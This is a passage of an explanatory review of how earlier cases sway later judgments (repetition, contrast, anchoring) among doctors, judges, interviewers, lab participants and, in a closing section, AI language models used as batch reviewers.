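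A more serious worry is that patients arrive in waves. A road accident can bring in several badly injured people at once, and a doctor who rightly admits them all will appear to be repeating her previous decision. To check for this, the team dropped every patient with the same diagnosis as the one before, which is a demanding test because the effect is strongest when consecutive patients are similar. They also accounted for the department's current admission rate and the latest decision by the doctor's colleagues, both of which should reflect a wave. They checked crowding, the number of patients a doctor was handling at once, and the number of admissions in the previous 12 hours, since full wards make it harder to admit anyone. The team concluded that the repetition is unrelated to the characteristics of the patients.

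Another check is to compare a doctor's first decision in a shift with her last decision in the previous shift. The correlation appears only within a shift, and the most recent decision accounts for most of it. If the doctor's lasting leniency caused the correlation, it should also appear between shifts.

Gradual changes in admission rates within a shift could still create a false lag effect. In *Decision Fatigue in Physicians*, three members of the team, Ye, Yi and Zhong, analysed 240,000 emergency visits and found that doctors admit a smaller share of patients as they treat more of them. But a steady fall from 35 to 25 percent over a long shift would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the measured lag effect. Jin and colleagues controlled for hours worked and patients treated, which should remove most of this bias, but not bias from mood changes that follow no schedule.

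The link between a doctor's consecutive decisions depended on how similar the patients were, so a change of mood is an unlikely explanation, since a mood should affect all patients alike. Her decisions were nearly independent when the two patients had little in common. She tended to make the same decision for patients who were alike in every respect, and opposite decisions for patients who differed only in severity. This pattern fits the memory model of Bordalo and colleagues better than the "thinking aversion" account in the early slides, which predicted alternation for dissimilar patients in general.

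The slides also report evidence against the hot-hand fallacy and a carry-over of sympathy as explanations. The previous patient's severity did not predict the current decision, and doctors who had just admitted a patient did not order more scans or painkillers for the next one.

Doctors also react to how the previous case turned out. Tradeoffs, a health-policy news outlet, describes a study of more than 80,000 births in which Manasvini Singh tested whether obstetricians follow a "win-stay, lose-switch" rule when choosing between vaginal and caesarean delivery. Singh found that they change the mode of delivery after complications in the previous case. A doctor who follows this rule repeats her previous choice after a good outcome and switches after a bad one, so her lag effect depends on how often outcomes are bad.

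### A recent diagnosis and a severe slide

A memorable case can influence a doctor's decisions beyond the next patient. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, studied tests for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that is easy to miss because its main symptom, shortness of breath, has many causes. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. The data cover 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to 7,370 doctors at 104 US veterans' hospitals.

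Doctors tested 9 percent of these patients on average. In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed an embolism, their testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), a relative increase of about 15 percent. Ly found no clear change over the following 50 days.

Several comparisons support the view that diagnosing an embolism caused the rise in testing. Testing for embolism did not clearly change after a doctor diagnosed a collapsed lung, and unrelated tests, such as hand X-rays, did not clearly change after an embolism diagnosis. Patients seen before and after the diagnosis were similar in age, sex, race and recorded risk factors, but the records contained only four of the seven factors in the standard risk score. Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were excessive or corrected a habit of testing too little.

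The earlier event here is a diagnosis rather than a decision to test, so this is not strictly a lag effect. It also changes few tests. The average doctor saw about 57 patients with shortness of breath in two and a half years, or fewer than one every ten days. At that rate, it would take more than a hundred diagnoses to produce one extra test.

Better evidence on consecutive cases comes from pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. In *The Influence of Disease Severity of Preceding Clinical Cases*, Frederick, Nelson and colleagues (2017) gave 152 pathologists 60 breast biopsies each, in a separately randomized order. Three experienced specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every slide. Pathologists were more likely to give a more severe diagnosis than the reference if they had just diagnosed invasive cancer or ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer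 confined to the milk ducts.

The odds ratio for overstating a slide after a severe case, compared with a mild one, was 1.28, with a range of 1.15 to 1.42. At that ratio, a pathologist who overstated 20 percent of slides after a mild case would overstate about 24 percent after a severe one. When some pathologists read the slides again in a new order at least six months later, the ratio was 1.17.

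Random order rules out waves of severe cases as the cause, so this is strong evidence that the decision-maker can cause repetition. One weakness is that some pathologists diagnose cancer more readily than others, which creates a spurious positive correlation between successive diagnoses unless the model accounts for each person's habits. Random order does not remove that problem, although most of the variation in the previous diagnosis should come from the slide itself.

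### Prison sentences after a murder case

Anchoring predicts longer sentences after a murder case, while contrast predicts shorter ones. Srinivasan found that sentences became longer, using data on 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, from March 2011 to December 2022. He excluded the murder cases and the sentences of co-defendants, and counted probation as zero days in prison.

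Srinivasan compared judges' other sentences in a window of 100 days around a first-degree murder sentence with those given by judges in the same courthouse who sentenced no murderer in that period. The comparison adjusted for the original charge and the defendant's age, sex and race. Before the murder sentence, the two groups' sentences differed by less than five days. In the ten days after it, the first group's sentences were 97 days longer than expected from the comparison, or 13 percent of the 756-day average. Over the next 90 days, the gap averaged 37 days.

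The direction of the effect is evidence against contrast as the main force, but it does not prove that the number of years in the murder sentence acted as the anchor. A murder hearing might instead leave a judge angry or afraid, or convinced that violent crime is more common than she thought. Srinivasan doubts the emotional explanation because the effect took about 40 days to fade, longer than emotions usually last. He also rules out lasting lessons, since those would not fade. Another concern is that a judge could postpone serious cases until a murder case was over, and the share of serious charges was about 2 percent higher in the following ten days. Srinivasan adjusts for the charge, and the parties usually schedule hearings weeks or months ahead, but he cannot rule out some sorting of cases by details missing from the records.

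The effect was 186 days greater for defendants of the murderer's race than for others. Black defendants make up 71 percent of the cases, and 76 percent of the murderers are Black, so a little under 60 percent of defendants probably share the murderer's race. Since the average effect is 97 days, the gap would leave almost no effect on defendants of a different race from the murderer. Srinivasan interprets the gap as a sign that judges are harsher on defendants who remind them of the murderer.

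The effect was 211 days greater for serious felonies than for lesser ones, a difference that was borderline statistically significant. Serious felonies resemble murder more, but they also carry longer sentences. If a murder case made every sentence 13 percent longer, it would add more days to a ten-year term than to a one-year term, so the gap in days is weak evidence that similarity matters.

Srinivasan's margins of error are probably too narrow throughout, because he assumes that sentences are independent of one another after his adjustments. One judge's sentences in the same fortnight may share influences missing from the records.

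Other evidence from courts suggests contrast over a longer period. Srinivasan cites a 2016 study of Pennsylvania courts in which Adi Leibovitch argues that judges sentence relative to the severity of their past cases. A judge used to grave crimes would then sentence a burglar more leniently than a colleague who mostly sees petty theft. Both findings could be true if one murder raises sentences for a few weeks while years of serious cases lower them.

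### Interviews, where a strong candidate hurts the next one

Interviewers compare candidates, and their records show a clear contrast effect. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied 29,466 interviews for a German study grant and 8,423 for jobs at a consulting company. The organisers assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random. Grant interviewers saw 12 candidates over two days and rated each from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a yes. Job interviewers saw three candidates a day.

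Two other evaluators also rated each candidate independently, and the researchers used the sum of their ratings as a measure of quality. This is a much better way to test whether a strong previous case hurts the next one than the asylum researchers had, since they could only predict an applicant's strength from a few facts in the file. The measure also avoids the bias that makes decisions in short sessions seem to alternate, because it does not come from the interviewer's own record.

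A stronger previous candidate lowered the current candidate's rating. For the grant, following a candidate who was one standard deviation better lowered the rating about a quarter as much as being one standard deviation worse oneself. For the jobs, it lowered the rating 45 percent as much. In relative terms, a candidate who followed a yes was about 15 percent less likely to get a yes for the grant and 40 percent less likely for the jobs.

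The effect persisted in the final decisions. Candidates were about 20 percent less likely to win the grant or job if, in one of their two interviews, the interviewer had said yes to the previous candidate. Grant interviewers showed the effect even though they were supposed to settle their ratings only after meeting everyone, which gave them time to make corrections. The grant program also tried informing evaluators about the effect, without success.

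The previous candidate mattered about three times as much as the average other candidate in the session, which is hard to explain with a simple quota. The effect was stronger when the two candidates had the same gender or field of study, and weaker after a longer break. It also shrank as the interviewer met more candidates in the session, but experience from earlier sessions did not reduce it.

Radbruch and Schiprowski favour a contrast effect over the gambler's fallacy, partly because a candidate's strength in one quality mainly affected the next candidate's rating on that same quality. An interviewer who simply expected a weaker person after a strong one would have less reason to lower the rating on that quality specifically. The researchers concede that a more elaborate theory of mistaken expectations could explain parts of the data.

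Uri Simonsohn and Francesca Gino had earlier studied about 9,000 MBA admissions interviews by 31 interviewers. As Radbruch and Schiprowski summarise the result, the more candidates an interviewer had favoured that day, the less likely the current one was to be admitted. Simonsohn and Gino attributed this to narrow bracketing, meaning that each interviewer treated the day as a separate pool and aimed for a self-imposed quota of positive decisions. This explanation predicts that many positive decisions in the morning reduce the chances of every afternoon candidate, regardless of who came immediately before them.

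### Speed dating and earnings news

In speed dating, people meet several partners for a few minutes each and say whether they want to see each one again. Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, found that people were less likely to say yes after meeting an attractive partner. Only recent partners had this effect, which is evidence against a quota on yeses and against people learning what to expect of the evening. Nearly all of the effect came from men's decisions. It was strongest for partners of middling attractiveness, for whom the decision was presumably hardest, and weakened somewhat with experience.

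Researchers can use financial markets to separate contrast from mistaken expectations. Companies announce their earnings on different days, and the surprise is the difference between the announced figure and what investors expected. Hartzmark and Shue found in *A Tough Act to Follow* that investors see today's earnings news as more impressive if another company's surprise yesterday was bad, and less impressive if it was good.

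The share price before an announcement already reflects what investors expect. If good news yesterday led them to expect bad news today, the price should fall before the announcement. If they misjudge the news itself, the error should appear in the price only after the announcement. Hartzmark and Shue use this difference in timing to identify the mistake as one of perception, which court and baseball records do not allow. They also argue that information passing from one announcement to the next cannot explain their results. But investors do not face a stream of yes-or-no cases, and a market price combines the judgments of many people.

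### Diving scores and the trouble with short rounds

Studies of sports judges have found bias both toward and away from the previous score. Research on gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics found that a good routine raised the next gymnast's score, while a study of the 2009 world championships found no effect of the previous routine. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, studied a sport in which a computer draws the starting order at random. He collected 3,872 scores from the finals of the 2012 and 2016 Games, where 11 judges scored eight pairs of divers in each event.

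When Kramer compared dives only within a round, a good dive went with a lower score for the next pair. Across whole events, the correlation between a score and the same judge's previous score was positive, ranging from 0.04 to 0.29, because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes, so high scores cluster early and low scores cluster late.

In the second analysis, Kramer computed a separate correlation for each judge in each round, so the result has the bias that makes short sessions seem to alternate. With eight scores in a round, the bias is −1/7, or about −0.14. Combining many rounds narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias.

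The starting order also stays the same throughout an event. If a strong pair happens to follow a weak one, every judge will give a high score after a low one in every round. The 3,872 scores therefore come from only eight random orders, which makes them weaker evidence of contrast than the interview records.

### Why the signs differ

The table lists these studies alongside those from the previous sections. "Repeat" means that judgments move toward the previous case or decision, and "reverse" means that they move away from it.

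| Setting | Judgment | Direction | Order of cases | Standard for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | Yes or no | Repeat | Close to random | Medical judgment |
| Pathologists | Severity category | Repeat | Random | Expert consensus |
| Cook County judges | Length of sentence | Repeat | Close to random | Legal range for each charge |
| Interviewers | Score and yes or no | Reverse | Close to random | Ratings by other evaluators |
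| Speed daters | Yes or no | Reverse | Close to random | Personal taste |
| Investors | Price | Reverse | Announcement dates | Later company results |
| Diving judges | Score | Reverse, weak evidence | Random, fixed for the event | Written criteria |
| Asylum judges | Yes or no | Reverse | Mostly order of filing | Legal test, truth unknown |
| Loan officers | Yes or no | Reverse | Random within fixed batches | Whether the loan performed |
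| Umpires | Yes or no | Reverse | Depends on the players | Strike zone |

Whether a judgment is yes-or-no or on a scale does not explain why the bias differs in direction. Doctors and asylum judges both give yes-or-no answers but err in opposite directions. Criminal sentences and interview ratings both lie on a scale but also move in opposite directions.

Non-random case order could exaggerate repetition among doctors, but it does not explain why some professions tend to repeat their previous decision and others to reverse it. Pathologists repeated themselves in a truly random sequence, while interviewers reversed themselves in a nearly random one. Having a clear standard does not explain the difference either, because umpires have a rulebook strike zone and pathologists have agreed diagnostic categories, yet umpires tend to reverse themselves and pathologists to repeat themselves.

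Similarity between consecutive cases strengthens both repetition and alternation. Doctors repeat themselves more when consecutive patients are alike. Asylum judges alternate more when consecutive applicants come from the same country, and interviewers show more contrast between candidates of the same gender or field. Uncertainty strengthens repetition among doctors and alternation among umpires. Inexperience also strengthens the effect in most of the studies, but interviewers' experience from earlier sessions made no difference. A queue of similar, borderline cases should therefore produce a larger effect, but these features alone do not predict whether decisions will repeat or alternate.

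The difference in severity or quality between otherwise similar cases is the best-supported explanation for why a previous decision sometimes makes the same decision more likely and sometimes the opposite one. In the emergency department, the same doctors repeated their previous decision when similar patients were equally ill and made the opposite one when one patient was much sicker. No other field study here shows both effects in one group of people doing the same job. But the doctors did not choose at random which patients to compare, and patients who differ in severity may also differ in ways the records leave out.

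Extending that finding to the other professions is conjecture. It might explain contrast among interviewers if consecutive candidates differ a lot in quality, but nobody has measured those differences in a way that allows comparison with emergency patients. Two results fit it badly. Murder is far more serious than most felonies, so sentences after a murder should have become shorter by contrast, but they became longer. In speed dating, the effect grew in proportion to the previous partner's attractiveness, with no sign that a small difference made judgments more alike. Jin and colleagues found repetition and Radbruch and Schiprowski found contrast, but both teams explain their results with the memory model.

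Another possibility is that the task determines the direction of the bias. Doctors, pathologists and sentencing judges look for danger or harm, and a severe case may keep that danger in mind. Interviewers and speed daters choose the best from a group, which invites comparison. None of these studies varied the task while keeping the cases the same, so they cannot test this idea. Asylum judges do not fit it well, because they also assess danger, in their case the danger an applicant would face if deported, yet they alternate.

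## Laboratory and survey experiments on the order of cases

An experimenter can give two groups of people the same case and change only what they judge before it. If the experimenter assigns people to the groups at random, a reliable difference between their answers must come from the earlier cases. Court and hospital records don't allow this comparison because each case appears in them only once.

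### The same case after strong or weak ones

Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, asked 152 students in the Basque Country to sentence five offenders. Each student read short descriptions of the crimes one by one and chose a prison term from seven options within the range that Spanish law allows. The fifth crime was the same violent robbery for everyone, with a legal range of 12 to 36 months. For half the students, the first four crimes were more serious, such as negligent homicide, and for the other half they were milder, such as threatening behaviour.

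Students who had just dealt with grave crimes gave the robber shorter terms. They chose 12 or 16 months more often than the other group, and 32 or 36 months less often. Anchoring would have had the opposite effect, because these students had been choosing from terms of up to five years, while the other group had seen none above two. One weakness of the design is that every crime was shown with its legal range. The robbery's maximum was the lowest that the students given grave crimes had seen and the highest that the other group had seen, so the students may have reacted to these figures as well as to the crimes.

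Judges in Cook County gave longer sentences after a murder case. Rodríguez and Blanco suggest that contrast occurs when people judge each case separately, and anchoring when they combine several pieces of information into one judgment, such as a prosecutor's request and the facts of the crime. This does not explain the Cook County result, because those judges also sentenced each defendant separately.

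In a 2019 article summarised in Palo Alto University's *It's all relative*, Max Butterfield and Alexandra Bitter found the same kind of contrast in two studies with 100 participants each. In one, people imagined sitting on a grand jury, which decides whether a prosecutor has enough evidence for a trial. They all judged the same three target cases after first judging cases with either weaker or stronger evidence. Those who had seen the weaker cases were more likely to send the target cases to trial. In the other study, people imagined sitting on a parole board, and prisoners seemed more rehabilitated to those who had first read weaker applications.

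Butterfield and Bitter propose showing board members a standard comparison case before each real one, so everyone starts from the same reference point. They had not tested this. They also hope a warning might be enough, but the German study-grant program warned its interviewers about the contrast effect without success.

### Pairs of legal dilemmas

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople. Three of the studies varied the order of two similar cases that people tend to decide differently.

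In Study 1, 199 British adults played the judge in a civil case. A patient wants to end his life in the hospital so that his organs can save two other people, and he and the hospital ask the court whether this would be lawful. The patient has multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. Each participant decided both versions, in random order.

In Study 2, about 200 people acted as jurors in two murder trials modelled on an English case of 1884. In both, three shipwrecked sailors are starving in a lifeboat, and two of them kill and eat the third. In one trial, all three had agreed to draw lots, and the captain lost. In the other, the captain and the mate had secretly decided to kill the apprentice. Study 3 repeated the trial over the apprentice's death with new participants, who judged it either on its own or after the trial over the captain's death.

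The table shows how often people granted the patient's application or acquitted the sailors.

| Case | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with multiple sclerosis (Study 1) | 62% | 39% |
| Patient with depression (Study 1) | 21% | 9% |
| Captain killed after drawing lots (Study 2) | 63% | 52% |
| Apprentice killed by surprise (Study 2) | 29% | 18% |
| Apprentice killed by surprise (Study 3) | 29% | 8% |

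No single explanation from the earlier list fits all of these results. A wish to be consistent would explain why people who had just refused the patient with depression also refused the one with multiple sclerosis, but not why people convicted the apprentice's killers more often after a trial in which most people acquitted. Contrast would explain the second result but not the first.

Troop and Lagnado tested a third explanation, that one case draws attention to a consideration people would otherwise miss. After the captain's trial, jurors may notice that the apprentice's killers could also have drawn lots. But when a prosecutor simply pointed this out in Study 3, 75 percent of participants convicted, compared with 71 percent without the remark and 92 percent after the captain's trial. In Study 5, a prosecutor told 100 people about the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving crew drew lots. The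 story made them much more likely to name a fairer way of choosing the victim (37 versus 9 percent) but hardly more likely to convict (68 versus 63 percent).

Study 4 tested whether group discussion would bring out the missing consideration. The conviction rate was 72 percent both for people who decided alone and for those who first talked in a group of about six. Only 29 people decided alone, however, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

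In the published peer review, a referee suggested that the fair procedure in the captain's case makes the apprentice's killing look more outrageous by contrast. Troop and Lagnado replied that, without a theory of why outrage should grow this way, the suggestion risks restating the result instead of explaining it.

In all five rows of the table, people were harsher on a case when they judged it second. A simpler explanation could be a serial position effect, in which people judge any second dilemma of this kind more strictly. Troop and Lagnado emphasise that only one case in each pair changed much, which a uniform shift would not produce. In Study 2, this is true of the ratings of how reasonable the sailors' defence was, which fell by 15 points out of 100 for the apprentice's killers and 5 for the captain's. But the acquittal rates fell by similar amounts, about 11 and 10 percentage points.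 A group that first judged an unrelated case would show whether the content of the earlier case matters.

These experiments also randomize the previous case but not the participant's decision on it. In Study 2, 63 percent of participants gave the same verdict in both trials, compared with about 46 percent expected if the two verdicts were unrelated. Some of that agreement must arise because some people are stricter than others, just as pooling lenient and strict judges in court records creates repetition that the previous decision did not cause.

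### Separating the previous case from the previous answer

Someone who has just judged a strong case has usually said yes to it, so it is hard to distinguish the case's effect on the next decision from the answer's effect. Psychologists who study perception have found several ways to separate the two.

Pegors, Mattar and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments*, separated the effect of the previous response from that of the previous face. According to *Sequential effects in preference decision*, people alternated between rating how attractive a face was and how dark the hair was. A hair rating doesn't measure attractiveness, so the previous rating was no longer tied to the previous face's attractiveness. Ratings moved toward the previous response and away from the previous face's attractiveness.

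Another method is to include trials with no pattern to see, so that people decide without real evidence. In a yes-or-no task about the orientation of a pattern, *Laws of concatenated perception* compared the decisions that followed a trial of pure visual noise with those that followed a clear pattern. It reports that previous decisions and previous patterns had opposite effects, though the evidence for the effect of patterns fell just short of the usual statistical threshold.

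Fritsche, Mostert and de Lange also studied judgments of orientation. According to their abstract, which MindBlog (2017) reprints, people's decisions shifted toward the orientation of the previous pattern, while their perception shifted away from it, especially when both patterns appeared in the same place. The researchers speculate that perception helps detect changes, while decisions draw on a longer period to form a stable picture of the world.

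Rats' judgments are also biased away from the previous stimulus. In *Dynamics of history-dependent perceptual judgment*, Hachen, Reinartz and colleagues (2021) trained rats to classify vibrations as strong or weak. After a weak vibration, the rats were more likely to classify the next one as strong, regardless of their previous choice or whether it had been rewarded.

Earlier studies had found that people repeat a choice more after a confident decision, but also more after weak evidence, which normally leaves people unsure. In *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in judgments about moving dots. Confidence affected the tendency to repeat the previous choice, while the strength of the evidence affected a separate push away from it. Weak evidence can therefore lead to more repetition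 because it pushes people away from the previous choice less.

Not all vision researchers accept this division. Some find that perception itself is drawn toward the previous stimulus and that the previous response contributes little. The direction of the bias can also depend on how long ago the earlier stimulus appeared. In *A Bayesian and efficient observer model explains concurrent attractive and repulsive history*, 23 people reported the orientation of patterns shown in random order. Their reports were biased by up to 1.7 degrees toward the pattern shown about five seconds earlier, and away from patterns further back.

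### What the split implies for the field results

If both forces operate, they partly cancel, and the lag effect is what remains. Suppose that approving a proposal rather than rejecting it raises a reviewer's score for the next one by 0.2 points, and that each extra point of quality in the previous proposal lowers that score by 0.1. If the proposals she approves are on average one point better than those she rejects, a yes raises the next score by a net 0.1, and she tends to repeat her last decision. If they are four points better, a yes lowers the next score by a net 0.2, and she tends to alternate. The same habits would therefore produce positive autocorrelation in one queue and negative autocorrelation in another.

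This matches the finding that emergency doctors repeat their previous decision when the next patient is equally ill and reverse it when the next patient's severity differs greatly. It also matches laboratory work on faces. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (Kramer, Jones and Sharma, 2013) reports that judgments of consecutive faces tend to move closer together when the faces are similar and can move apart when they are dissimilar. In *Love at second sight*, 16 students looked at photographs and said whether each face was attractive. They said yes more often after an attractive face, the opposite of what happened in speed dating. The last answer may influence quick judgments of photographs more than decisions made after several minutes with a person.

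Including the quality of the previous case in the regression gives a stricter test. Based on the laboratory results, a previous yes should raise the chance of another yes, and a stronger previous case should lower it. The field studies only partly match this prediction. Emergency doctors showed only the first effect, and interviewers showed the second. Asylum judges showed nearly the reverse of the predicted pattern, as they were less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case, and the strength of that case hardly affected their decisions.

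The rough measure of case strength may partly explain the result for asylum judges, but the result for umpires is harder to explain away. Umpires alternated even after a borderline pitch that they had called wrongly. After such a call, both forces should favor repetition, unless the umpire saw the pitch the way he called it.

The balance between the two forces also varies from person to person. *Choice- and trial-history effects on causality perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder* found that people who had just judged one event to be the cause of another were more likely to do so again, and that this tendency was about half as strong in people with the disorder. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task-Dependent Signatures* found that people more prone to psychotic-like experiences showed a weaker push from the previous stimulus in one task and tended to alternate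 their choices in another.

### Pauses and feedback

In coin-flip experiments, Gold and Hester found that people expect a reversal after a run less strongly if the coin "rests" before the next flip. The rest doesn't change a fair coin's odds, but it apparently makes the next flip feel less like part of the same run. Asylum judges also seemed to alternate more between cases on the same day, though that difference was within the margin of error.

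Fritsche and colleagues varied the pause between seeing a pattern and answering. A longer pause pulled answers more strongly toward the previous pattern, and the researchers suspect that people's memory of the current pattern drifted toward the ones they had seen recently. A break between cases may therefore reduce alternation, while a delay between reading a case and deciding it could increase repetition. Nobody has tested this second possibility with cases as complex as a loan file.

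Feedback may matter more than pauses. *Sequential effects in preference decision* describes Matthews and Stewart's 2009 study of price estimates. Without feedback, estimates moved toward the person's previous estimate and away from the previous product's true price. When people learned the true price after each answer, the pull of their previous estimate largely disappeared, and their estimates moved toward the previous true price instead of away from it. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) found similar biases in judgments of faces and ringtones, but there feedback removed the push away from the previous item and only weakened the pull toward the previous judgment. Asylum judges and loan officers rarely get this kind of feedback before their next case.

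### Categories that widen as their examples become rare

Earlier cases can also change a standard gradually, over dozens of decisions. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. By the end, those participants called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who saw a stable mix kept the same boundary between blue and not blue.

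When blue dots became rarer, people called more borderline dots blue. They did so even when the researchers said that blue dots would definitely become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency, and whether the change was sudden or gradual. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer borderline dots blue. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare.

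The seventh study comes closest to a reviewer's job. Participants played members of an institutional review board, a committee that decides whether research on people is ethical enough to go ahead. They approved or rejected 240 study proposals that other people had rated on a scale from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, one group began to see fewer unethical proposals. That group rejected ambiguous proposals more often in the last 48 than in the first 48. The group that saw a stable mix of proposals did not, so fatigue or practice alone cannot explain the change.

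This effect depends on the mix of many earlier cases, not on the last answer as a lag effect does. Like contrast, it makes a doubtful proposal look worse after a long run of good ones. As proposals improve, a reviewer may therefore keep rejecting a substantial share of them and conclude that they are as bad as ever.

Other researchers have since tested how general the effect is. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin*, reports that Sean Devine and colleagues found it in judgments of women's bodies. When thin bodies became more common, people's idea of a normal weight changed. But Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point out that later work found no such change for men's bodies, which would be odd if the effect were an automatic response to any change in the mix of cases.

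The leading explanation is that people judge a case partly by its rank among recent cases and partly by its place between the extremes they have seen. Suppose proposals score from 1 to 10 in equal numbers. A proposal with a 5 is better than 40 percent of them. If proposals below 5 then fall to 6 percent of the total, the same proposal is better than only 6 percent and looks like one of the worst. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari that supports this account. In that study, the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also became more extreme, so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position.

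Simple learning does not explain this effect. A system that learns to make as few errors as possible will favor the common category when it is unsure. Albrecht and Spektor found this bias in a small neural network trained on examples in which one category became rare. In a test with few examples of the rare category, the network recognized 61 percent of them and nearly all of the common ones.

As targets become rarer, radiologists and others who search images for them miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, a pattern called the low prevalence effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives the example of breast screening, where cancer may be present in 0.5 percent of images. In the low prevalence effect, people narrow a category as its members become rarer, while Levari and colleagues found that people widen it. Feedback may explain part of the difference, since people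 who learn the right answers discover how rare the targets are, while people without feedback can only compare each case with the others. The task may also matter, because people searching an image can give up too soon, which can't happen when they judge a single dot.

### Untrained participants, low stakes and short sequences

None of these experiments shows how large the effect would be in a real caseload. Troop and Lagnado chose pairs of dilemmas because most people decide them differently, and Rodríguez and Blanco presented four grave crimes in a row, which would seldom happen in a random queue. The 24-point fall in approval of the patient with multiple sclerosis therefore does not indicate the size of the lag effect among asylum judges.

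Participants also had little at stake. Troop and Lagnado paid their online participants 50 to 70 pence, and the students in the Basque Country finished all five sentences in 10 to 15 minutes. Loan officers alternated less when their pay depended on accuracy, but people judging blue dots still widened the category when money was at stake. Training also matters, since asylum judges and loan officers alternated less with experience. Troop and Lagnado suggest that a senior judge might be less likely than a layperson to overlook a relevant consideration.

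Sequences of two or five cases cannot show whether an effect persists, fades or accumulates over hundreds of decisions. Levari and colleagues used much longer sequences, but their 240 proposals had to be short enough for volunteers to read. Neither Troop and Lagnado nor Rodríguez and Blanco asked people how strong they expected the next case to be. Asking this would have helped to separate the gambler's fallacy from contrast.

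The legal dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so the experiments show that order changes decisions, but not which order gives better ones. If judging the captain's trial helps jurors see what was wrong with killing the apprentice, their second verdict may be better informed.

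## AI models as reviewers: tests of order and anchoring

A language model used as a reviewer retains nothing from one call to the next unless the surrounding software passes it on. Developers can therefore have it judge each case with no memory of the previous one, which human reviewers cannot do.

A model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens and calculates the probability of each from all the text before it. If a developer puts 30 proposals in one prompt, the model's input for its twelfth verdict contains all 30 proposals and its first eleven verdicts. In a long conversation with one proposal per message, the input contains the earlier proposals and verdicts but not the later proposals. If the developer makes a separate call for each proposal, the input contains no other proposals or verdicts, so a previous verdict cannot influence the next one.

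Developers often choose the first arrangement because the proposals then share one copy of the instructions, which costs less.

### Thirty proposals in one prompt

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, tested the first arrangement on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. Each model accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in a new random order each time. Gemini accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that followed an acceptance, a difference of −6.4 percentage points (95 percent range −8.9 to −3.9).

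The design itself may account for part of this gap. Every prompt contained the same 30 proposals, a fixed batch like the loan officers' sessions, so a model that always gave each proposal the same verdict would show a gap of −1/29, or −3.4 points. Gemini was also more lenient in some prompts than in others, which pushes the gap the other way. Li and Ding account for both with a regression:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + β × previous verdict + γ (first proposal only) + leniency in this prompt

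The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of acceptance to the chance of rejection. As in the earlier regressions, a negative β means that the model alternates, and β was negative for all three models. For GPT and Claude, Li and Ding also included the verdicts two and three places back. The table applies their coefficients to a proposal that has an even chance of acceptance after three rejections.

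| Last three verdicts, oldest first | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| reject, reject, reject | 50% | 50% |
| accept, reject, reject | 50% | 42% |
| reject, accept, reject | 50% | 41% |
| reject, reject, accept | 37% | 26% |
| accept, accept, accept | 37% | 15% |

For a borderline proposal, the lag effect is about −13 points for Gemini and −24 for Claude, several times larger than for asylum judges or umpires. The most recent verdict has the largest effect, as it did for the judges and umpires, which is evidence against a quota.

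The first proposal in a prompt has no predecessor, and the models differed in how they treated it. When Li and Ding simulated six equally good proposals with Claude's coefficients, the first had a 91 percent chance of acceptance and the second had a 42 percent chance. With Gemini's coefficients, the first proposal did slightly worse than the others.

To check the regression, Li and Ding collected 100 new prompts per model and measured how often each verdict followed another. Of these 36 frequencies, 34 fell within the ranges the regression predicted. Li and Ding stress that the pattern is specific to these models and this task. The regression leaves out the previous proposal's quality, so β could reflect a contrast effect.

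### Changing only the model's earlier verdicts

Researchers can change a model's earlier verdicts without changing the cases, which is harder to do with a person. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 25 items per prompt. They stopped a model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, replaced its earlier verdicts with those it had given to a different set of items, and let it continue, without changing any item's text. Replacing the verdicts changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions about whether social-media comments were harmful and whether students' short answers were correct. Replacing the neighbouring texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9 to 26 percent.

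Earlier verdicts and earlier cases therefore each affect later verdicts. However, Xie and Alanwar report how many decisions changed but not in which direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a previous yes made the next yes less likely. Swapping verdicts also creates mismatches, such as a harsh verdict beside a harmless comment, which may affect the model in ways that a real sequence would not.

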